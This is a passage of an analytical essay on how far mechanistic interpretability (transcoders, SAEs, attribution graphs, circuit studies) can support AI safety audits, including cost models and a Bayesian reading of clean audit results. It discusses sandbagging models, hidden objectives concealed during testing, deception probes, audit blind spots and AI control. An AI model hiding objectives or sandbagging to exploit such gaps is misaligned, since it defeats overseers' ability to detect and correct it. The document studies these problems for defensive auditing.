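Features don't capture all of the model's activity. The normalized reconstruction error was 21.7% for the Haiku transcoder and 11.5% for the largest transcoder of an 18-layer research model. These figures are averages over ordinary text, not the share of behaviors the transcoder misses. The missing activity may affect what a model can do more than one would expect from these percentages. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million features. The model then performed only as well as one trained with about 10% of GPT-4's computing budget.

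The error may also be largest where an auditor most needs an explanation, such as on jailbreaks, which often contain unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a request for password-stealing software, disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters. The model refused, but the researchers could not trace why, because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words in the graph were error nodes. This did not surprise them, since the transcoder had been trained on more typical text.

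Attribution graphs also originally left out why a model attends to particular words. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traced this answer to the earlier "Sally" but could not show why the model attended to that word. Graphs for multiple-choice questions had the same problem. The model answered "B" because it attended to option B, but the graph left out how it identified B as correct.

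Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, partly closed this gap. An attention head decides where to look by giving each earlier position a score. Apart from some bias and error terms, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

score = sum of qᵢ × wᵢⱼ × kⱼ

Here qᵢ is the activity of a feature at the position the head attends from, kⱼ is the activity of a feature at a position it might attend to, and wᵢⱼ is a weight fixed by the head. If the two activities are 2 and 3 and the weight is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. Sorting the pairs by size shows which ones contributed most to the score.

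In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important heads seemed to attend both to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles. Removing the "name of aunt or uncle" features from these heads' input at "Sally" made the model stop repeating the name and predict generic names for aunts instead. In the multiple-choice example, some heads attended to features for a correct answer.

The extension also has drawbacks. Kamath and colleagues trained SAEs at every layer instead of using a cross-layer transcoder, so the connections through MLP blocks are no longer linear and may apply only to the prompt under study. Positions also compete for a head's attention, so a head may attend to one word because something suppressed its attention to another. The scores contain this information, but researchers still have to find it by hand.

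Other omissions come from gaps in the list of features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, first released in 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could name all of the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. An SAE has a limited number of features, and training favors using them for common concepts, so rare concepts are the most likely to be missing. A dangerous behavior that the model seldom shows could well depend on a rare concept.

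A larger dictionary would include more of these concepts, but it also tends to split common ones into narrower features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a general "say 'during'" feature that was active on all 12, but found none. Each feature covered only some of the prompts, and features became less general as the transcoder grew. In a related fault, called feature absorption, a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs. A general feature for American cities might then respond to every American city except New York and Los Angeles. An auditor who monitored one feature for deception could see it stay inactive while several narrower features responded.

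Researchers have seen possible signs of the same problem in other models. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 features on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. On attention-layer outputs, the model's performance was less stable with the larger SAE. They suggest splitting and absorption as possible reasons but did not isolate the cause.

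A graph shows only active features. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and recognizing a famous name suppresses them. To explain why the model makes up an answer, researchers need to know why those features were inactive. The researchers found the features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". Such contrasting prompts are the main tool of a task-based study, and the researchers had to suspect that familiarity mattered before they could write them.

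Someone also has to interpret the features that appear. In their study of addition, Ameisen and colleagues could check a feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and they found many mistakes in the labels they had based on ordinary text. For example, they had labeled a feature as representing any sum ending in 5, when it actually represented a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They expect such mistakes to be worse for subjects like refusal, where nobody can list every case.

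### Coverage one task at a time

A circuit made of attention heads and MLP blocks has no reconstruction error or missing features, because these components are the model's own parts. Every computation on a given prompt passes through them. But each component does many jobs, and the search keeps only the components that affect the chosen metric.

The larger limitation is that a task-based study covers only one behavior. According to *MechRL* (2026), which trains an AI agent to search for connections, automated methods replace only that search. Researchers still have to choose a dataset and metric for each new behavior.

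Ten chosen-task circuit studies cover at most ten behaviors, and probably less, since a circuit found on one variant of a task often fails on another. The circuit found also depends on the choice of contrasting prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes how the circuit for completing a range of years can change substantially depending on whether the altered prompt contains a year ending in "01" or "00".

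Automation has made the search much faster. Most studies use gradient estimates, but another method, information flow routes, works backward from the output and measures how closely each incoming vector resembles the sum it contributes to. This method needs only one run and no contrasting prompts, and according to the review it is roughly 100 times faster than ACDC.

This could make the weakest condition in the chain easier to meet, because researchers can trace predictions on ordinary text without first building a dataset. The method is then much like an attribution graph, except that its units are the model's own components and have no labels. Researchers still have to choose which predictions to trace and work out what the components do.

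Speeding up the search does little to shorten the other steps. Suppose a study takes 100 hours: 30 to choose the behavior and prepare the prompts, 20 to search, and 50 to explain the circuit. Making the search 100 times faster cuts it to 0.2 hours and the total to 80.2. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) also distinguishes locating a circuit from explaining it, and notes that explanation still largely requires human analysis.

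### Compute for a feature dictionary

Decomposition uses most of its resources before anyone can ask a question. Published figures vary widely, partly because they describe different things. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) reports two training runs, each for an SAE on a single layer, and *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the time for one SAE on a language model. The figures from Ameisen and colleagues are estimates for cross-layer transcoders, which cover every layer.

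| Source | What the training produces | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* | One SAE | About 24 (A100) |
| *Teach the Way It Thinks* | One SAE on Qwen3-1.7B | 116 (A100) |
| *Teach the Way It Thinks* | One SAE on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 352 (A100) |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Transcoder for Gemma 2 2B, 2 million features | About 210 (H100, estimated) |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Transcoder for Gemma 2 9B, 5 million features | About 3,844 (H100, estimated) |

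The H100 is a faster chip than the A100, so the hours are not equivalent. The two Qwen runs differ by a factor of three even though they used the same kind of chip, the models are similar in size, and the SAEs were trained on the same text.

Training a single-layer SAE takes little compute, but it covers only one layer of the model. At 116 A100 hours per SAE, covering all 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B would take about 3,250 hours. Compute also rises steeply with model size. The larger of the two Gemma models is 4.5 times the size of the smaller one, but its transcoder takes an estimated 18 times as much computation, because that transcoder has more features and trains on more text.

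The largest projects are much bigger than these. The Haiku transcoder was trained on about 16 billion tokens, compared with 3 billion in the estimate for Gemma 2 9B. Anthropic compared its move from small models to Claude 3 Sonnet with going from a bottle rocket to a Saturn V. Sharkey and colleagues say it is unclear how the cost of training such dictionaries compares with that of training the model itself.

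### When the outlay pays for itself

Once the dictionary exists, answering a question can be quick. Lindsey and colleagues report that an experienced person can spot the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes, and that the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours. Testing that explanation on the real model can take longer. These times apply when the method works. If a failed graph also takes two hours and only one in four succeeds, each success takes eight hours of work on average.

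The alternative is to guess a mechanism and test the guess, which Lindsey and colleagues call "guess and probe". If a question takes g guesses on average and each test takes t hours, the cost for Q questions is:

Q × g × t

A decomposition has an initial cost of F and then takes d hours per question, which gives:

F + Q × d

The two are equal at the break-even point:

Q = F / (g × t − d)

This assumes that every graph works. Suppose instead that only a share s of them do, and that the researcher returns to guessing after a failure. Each question then costs d hours for the graph, plus the full cost of guessing in the remaining 1 − s of cases:

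F + Q × (d + (1 − s) × g × t)

Setting this equal to the cost of guessing alone gives:

Q = F / (s × g × t − d)

The initial work can save effort overall only if the share of graphs that work, multiplied by the effort of guessing, is greater than the effort of reading a graph. For example, if a quarter of the graphs work, guessing has to take more than four times as much effort as reading a graph.

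Researchers seldom report how many hours a task-based study took, so this worked example uses illustrative inputs. The estimate of 3,844 H100 hours for Gemma 2 9B comes to about $11,500 at $3 an hour, which equals 115 hours of work by a researcher who costs $100 an hour. Adding 400 hours to set up the training and the software brings F to 515 hours. The example also assumes that each test of a guess takes 10 hours and each graph takes 2.

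| Guesses per question | Hours per question by guessing | Break-even if every graph works | Break-even if a quarter work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 65 questions | 1,030 questions |
| 2 | 20 | 29 | 172 |
| 4 | 40 | 14 | 65 |
| 10 | 100 | 6 | 23 |
| 50 | 500 | 2 | 5 |

The number of questions needed to justify training a transcoder depends mostly on how hard the mechanism is to guess. A team would need 172 questions if a typical question takes two guesses, but only five if it takes 50.

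F may be close to zero for an outside researcher who uses a published dictionary. He et al. have announced a public release of their Qwen3 SAEs, and several other groups have released dictionaries for open models. With one of these, the researcher can save time from the first question, as long as s × g × t exceeds d. A developer with a new private model has to spend the full F, and may have to spend it again when the model changes. The blue team in the sandbagging game did without SAEs because of the time needed to train them. Reusing an old dictionary avoids training a new one, but may miss whatever the model's new training added.

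The formula also assumes that guessing eventually succeeds. If nobody thinks of the right mechanism, no number of tests will find it, and the average number of guesses is meaningless. For an unanticipated behavior, the break-even point therefore understates the value of any method that can find a mechanism nobody had listed. Searching a decomposition will also fail, however long it continues, if the decomposition lacks the necessary feature.

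### Agents that propose and test hypotheses

AI agents are beginning to take over researchers' work in both approaches. Explaining a circuit has usually taken several researchers a substantial amount of time. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes a system for doing this. A researcher gives the system a task, a set of prompts and the circuit's components. An agent then studies each component separately, proposing hypotheses and designing experiments to test them, and a language model groups the components that seem to do the same job.

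*ADAG* (2026) automates the interpretation of attribution graphs. It gathers evidence about the important features, such as the texts that activate them, and has a language model describe the features and check the descriptions. Until now, people have done most of this by hand and without a standard procedure.

Reducing the labor per question can raise the break-even point or remove it. In the example with four guesses per question, suppose agents cut the time for a test from 10 hours to 1 but leave the time for a graph at 2. Then s × g × t is 1, which is less than d, so the transcoder never makes up for its initial outlay. If agents also cut the time for a graph to 0.2 hours, the break-even point rises from the original 65 questions to 644, because the time per question falls tenfold for both methods while the initial outlay stays the same.

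Agents can also test many more questions than people can, and 644 questions may not be many for a system that runs day and night. Agents could also shorten the 400 hours of setup, and if setup took 40 hours, the break-even point would fall to 194 questions. Quick testing therefore favors guessing when a team has a few questions, but matters less when the team plans to examine a model exhaustively.

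The effect of agents on coverage is harder to predict. An agent that reads feature labels continuously could greatly improve the chance of noticing something, which is the weakest condition for decomposition in the example. For task-based studies, an agent could propose thousands of behaviors and build a dataset for each, but in the circuit-explaining system a researcher still supplies the task. Even a long list of behaviors might lack variety, because agents built from the same language model may keep suggesting the same ideas and overlook the same possibilities.

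An agent's success on familiar circuits is also weak evidence that it could explain a new one. Wang and colleagues published their account of the indirect-object circuit in 2022, and a recent language model was probably trained on it. An agent that correctly identifies the name movers may be recalling that account, which would not help it explain a mechanism nobody has described.

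## What a clean result is worth

An audit by people or agents gives a clean result when it finds no problem. How much this should lower our estimate of the danger depends on how often the audit would have caught a dangerous model and how often it would have raised a false alarm about a safe one.

### Bayes' rule for an audit that finds nothing

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Let p be the probability, before the audit, that the model is dangerous. Let d be the detection rate, the chance that the audit raises an alarm if the model is dangerous, and f the false-alarm rate, the chance that it raises one if the model is safe. After a clean result, the probability becomes:

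P(dangerous | clean) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

The values in these examples are illustrative. Suppose that p is 10%, d is 25% and f is 5%. Of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous, and the audit misses 75 of them. The other 900 are safe, and the audit clears 855. Of the 930 models that get a clean result, 75 are dangerous, so a clean result lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to 8.1%.

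With a detection rate of 90%, the audit misses only 10 of the dangerous models. The probability that a model with a clean result is dangerous is then 10 in 865, or about 1%.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Probability of danger after a clean result | Probability of danger after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5% | 8.1% | 35.7% |
| 90% | 5% | 1.2% | 66.7% |
| 25% | 25% | 10% | 10% |

A weak audit can still be worth running, because an alarm from it more than triples the estimated probability of danger, though a clean result is much less informative. Published discoveries therefore show that a method can find something, but they give little help in interpreting a clean result from the same method.

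In the last row, the audit flags safe models as often as dangerous ones, so neither a flag nor a clean result changes the estimate. False alarms are a concern because auditors in the blinded games followed several false leads.

The detection rate depends on every link in the coverage chain, so one weak link is enough to keep it low. It also depends on whether the auditors anticipated the dangerous behavior. Suppose that half of the 100 dangerous models misbehave in anticipated ways and half in unanticipated ways, and that the audit catches 90% of the first group and 5% of the second. On average, it misses 5 models in the first group and 47.5 in the second. The probability of danger falls to 5.8%, but about 90% of the remaining danger is unanticipated. An auditor who measured detection only on anticipated behaviors would have used 90% in the formula and concluded that the probability was about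 1%.

### When a second audit misses the same things

A developer who wants more confidence can commission a second audit. Suppose it has the same 25% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate, and its errors are independent of the first audit's. It would catch about a quarter of the 75 dangerous models that the first one missed. After two clean results, the probability that a model is dangerous would be about 6.5%.

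If the second audit always gives the same result as the first, the probability stays at 8.1%. Real audits can come close to this. Two teams that trace graphs through the same transcoder will both miss any concept that the transcoder has no feature for, and two circuit studies that use the same templates will leave out the same inputs.

It would take clean results from ten independent audits with a 25% detection rate to lower the probability that a model is unsafe as far as one clean result from an audit with a 90% rate. Over those ten audits, a safe model would have a 40% chance of setting off at least one false alarm.

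### The warning from attribution graphs

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Lindsey and colleagues considered what attribution graphs could contribute to one. They think graphs might eventually help auditors look for deception or covert goals, and that auditors may already "get lucky" in some cases. But they write that finding no problem with their present methods would probably justify only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous, because there would be a significant chance that the methods had missed a problem.

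They did not quantify that chance. Their estimated success rate of one in four is measured over prompts, not dangerous models, so it is not a detection rate. But they seem to have in mind a change like a fall from 10% to 8%. The warning carries some weight because it comes from the people who developed the method.

### Why the results can look better than they are

A task-based circuit study produces a small diagram and a faithfulness score. The score measures how closely the circuit matches the model on one metric and one set of prompts, so a score of 0.9 does not mean that researchers understand 90% of the model. Even on those prompts, a highly faithful circuit can mix two separate mechanisms.

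A behavior may also have more than one circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination, where several pathways in a network are each sufficient to produce the same behavior. Méloux and collaborators searched toy networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations that fit equally well. A harmless explanation can therefore pass every test an auditor runs without ruling out a harmful one. More targeted interventions may distinguish the two, but only if someone has already thought of the alternative.

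A feature dictionary can look misleadingly complete, because it may have millions of labels on all sorts of subjects and the SAE may reconstruct activations well. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether good reconstruction means an SAE has found the right features. They invented 3,200 features, gave each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and generated activations that each combined about 20 of them. They then trained four types of SAE with the correct number of features and the correct sparsity.

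In the more realistic version, some features were common and others very rare. All four SAEs explained 71% of the variance in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%. The SAEs found the most frequent features and missed nearly all of the rare ones.

These percentages may not carry over to real models. The artificial features occurred independently, unlike the concepts in real text, and 100 dimensions is very few for 3,200 features. The task was still possible, since the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common. The other three SAEs explained about 67% of the variance while recovering almost no features, so a decent reconstruction score does not show that a dictionary is complete. The bias toward common features is also consistent with the London boroughs missing from the Claude 3 Sonnet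 dictionary.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Methods can also find things that are not there. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis identified regions of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis made a very large number of comparisons without correcting for the chance that some would look significant by accident.

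The equivalent test for interpretability is to analyze a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia, a family of language models. They used models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on several versions of each:

- The ordinary trained model.
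- Models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, matching the average and spread of the trained weights. In one version, they kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token.
- The model as it was before any training.
- A control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

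They sampled 100 features from each SAE and had a language model label them. Using only a feature's label, the model then judged whether the tokens marked in new texts were the ones that activated the feature. A good score means the label predicts when the feature is active.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The random versions did relatively worse in small models, which agrees with earlier work where the scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

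Heap and colleagues suggest that an untrained, random network can have features with accurate labels because of the text it processes. Most words are rare, and a random network still responds to the same word in a consistent way, so an SAE can learn a feature for that word and a language model can label it correctly. The features support this explanation, since those in the random networks tended to respond to one token or a few, while those in the trained network responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as more abstract features should.

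The researchers report that SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained chess-playing networks than in random ones, and they do not conclude that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. A commenter in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* says other interpretability researchers replied that the results are valid but partly reflect how the labels were produced and scored. The same commenter was not surprised, however, that SAEs learn features of the data more than features of the model. If that is right, a feature for deception may show only that deception occurs in the text.

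Korznikov and colleagues ran a different control. They left the language model alone and made part of the SAE random. In one version, the features' directions stayed at their random starting values throughout training. In another, the encoder's weights did, which largely fixed in advance which texts would activate each feature. In the mildest version, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. Their headline comparison was:

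| Test | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a known concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because only the mildest version closely matched trained SAEs on reconstruction and on changing facts, and that version could still learn a great deal. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can reach 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting point, whereas two random directions in the Gemma model studied would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The SAE explained only 58% of the variance with completely fixed directions and 60% with a fixed encoder. These stricter versions were also worse at changing facts. They detected known concepts about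 as well as trained SAEs, perhaps because a dictionary with tens of thousands of features will contain some that match a concept by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, makes a similar criticism of SAEBench, the standard set of tests. At some settings, scores on two of the six measures he examined got worse as an SAE trained, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better. The most reliable measure used the 113 classification tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues. But those tasks all test concepts that somebody named, so even a reliable score on them would not show whether a dictionary contains a feature nobody thought to test.

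Discoveries like the planned rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku have better support than these scores because the researchers confirmed them with interventions. The fact-changing test also uses an intervention, but the researchers trained a filter to pick whichever features made the change succeed, which gives a partly random SAE more chance to score well.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends repeating every analysis on a randomized network and testing whether the real network's result is clearly different. When the paper applied this check to probes, some apparent discoveries disappeared and others shrank. It treats this check as a low bar. A safety auditor would also want to try the method on a trained model known not to have the behavior being sought, as in the sandbagging game. Both controls help estimate the false-alarm rate, but not how many dangerous models the method would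 miss.

### The case against relying on behavior alone

Regulators increasingly want evidence that dangerous properties are absent. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) examined 21 laws, frameworks and policies, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB-53. They argue that these documents presume evidence that behavioral tests cannot supply, such as evidence about hidden objectives. A model that hides an objective during every test produces the same record as a model that never had one. The tests' detection rate for such a model is zero, so by Bayes' rule, passing them is no reason to think a model safe.

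Assurance is called "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check or if the evidence does not support the conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true.

One reply is that good behavioral tests, combined with a safety case, can put a useful limit on risk, as they do for aircraft and medical devices. Seth and Sankarapu accept this for narrower claims, such as limits on bias. For hidden objectives, they answer that engineers know much more about how aircraft fail than about how neural networks fail, and that physics limits the conditions an aircraft can encounter.

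Real models do not hide their objectives perfectly. In AuditBench, the most successful tools used only inputs and outputs, so behavioral tests can have a detection rate well above zero. This weakens the claim that such tests provide no evidence about hidden objectives, but passing them still does not prove that a model has none. Looking inside the model cannot currently prove that either, and Seth and Sankarapu do not say that it can.

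They propose a voluntary trial instead. A developer would make a specific claim, for example that a model reliably refuses to help with biological weapons, and support it with three kinds of internal evidence:

1. A linear probe that recognizes the relevant requests.
2. A patching experiment that identifies the components needed for the refusal.
3. A comparison showing that the probe's direction or the circuit appeared during safety training.

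An independent verifier would repeat the work on secure hardware, against thresholds set beforehand, and publish the result even if it failed.

Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection to their approach is that it could replace fragile behavioral evidence with fragile internal evidence. They answer that three separate lines of evidence are less likely to agree by accident. This is reasonable, but the lines are less separate than they appear. All three concern the same claim and the same model, and if they also use similar prompts, they could all miss the same exception. The trial would also be of little use for finding unanticipated behavior, because the developer has to name the behavior in the claim.

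### The case against mechanistic interpretability

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the field deserves fewer resources. They doubt that anyone could explain the behavior of a modern model, whose weights take up terabytes, briefly enough for a person to grasp. They think AI researchers should study larger patterns, just as meteorologists predict the weather without following individual molecules.

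For an auditor, their most important point is that a short explanation leaves out unusual cases, which are often where the risks are. They also say that more than a decade of work has produced almost no returns. They give the example of a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers took months to find the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model involved in one task. Those parts did less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

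The philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) defend the opposite view in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, arguing that safety requires understanding how a trained system works as a whole, which piecemeal explanations do not provide. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. If this hypothesis is correct, an explanation could be smaller than the network, but it might still be too long to use.

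An auditor can find a problem without understanding the whole model, so the best reply does not depend on settling that question. The cluster of harmful replies in OLMo 2, discovered after Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote, was enough to expose a failure. Their argument about exceptions is a strong reason to distrust a clean result, but a much weaker reason to dismiss a reported problem.

Their preferred alternative, representation engineering, usually begins with a concept such as honesty and finds how the model represents it, so it cannot replace methods that search for concepts nobody has named. A more moderate skeptic in the debate *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* says that current work explains too little of what models do to be useful, but that it is hard to be confident a new field will fail.

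### One layer among several

The remaining position is that interpretability is one imperfect safeguard among several. The Google DeepMind team took roughly this view when it kept SAEs as one of several tools. Bayes' rule supports this view, since even a weak audit helps if its misses are independent of those of the other safeguards.

A long list of checks can create false reassurance if the checks share a weakness. More checks also mean more false alarms, and people may distrust even a correct alarm, as the blue team in the sandbagging game did with its deception probes.

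A developer can address this by choosing checks that fail in different ways. In the same game, the blue team caught the sandbagging model Cedar by training it, after failing to catch it by reading its transcripts. This is only one case, and a developer would need to run the same checks on many models to measure how often the checks miss the same models.

Some safeguards, such as AI control, do not depend on detection. AI control limits what a model can do and monitors its actions, on the assumption that the model may be misaligned. Seth and Sankarapu see control and internal evidence as complementary, because control limits risk only while its restrictions hold, whereas internal evidence concerns the model itself. Control could reduce the harm from a behavior that every audit had missed, but its designers still have to anticipate the kinds of harm to guard against.
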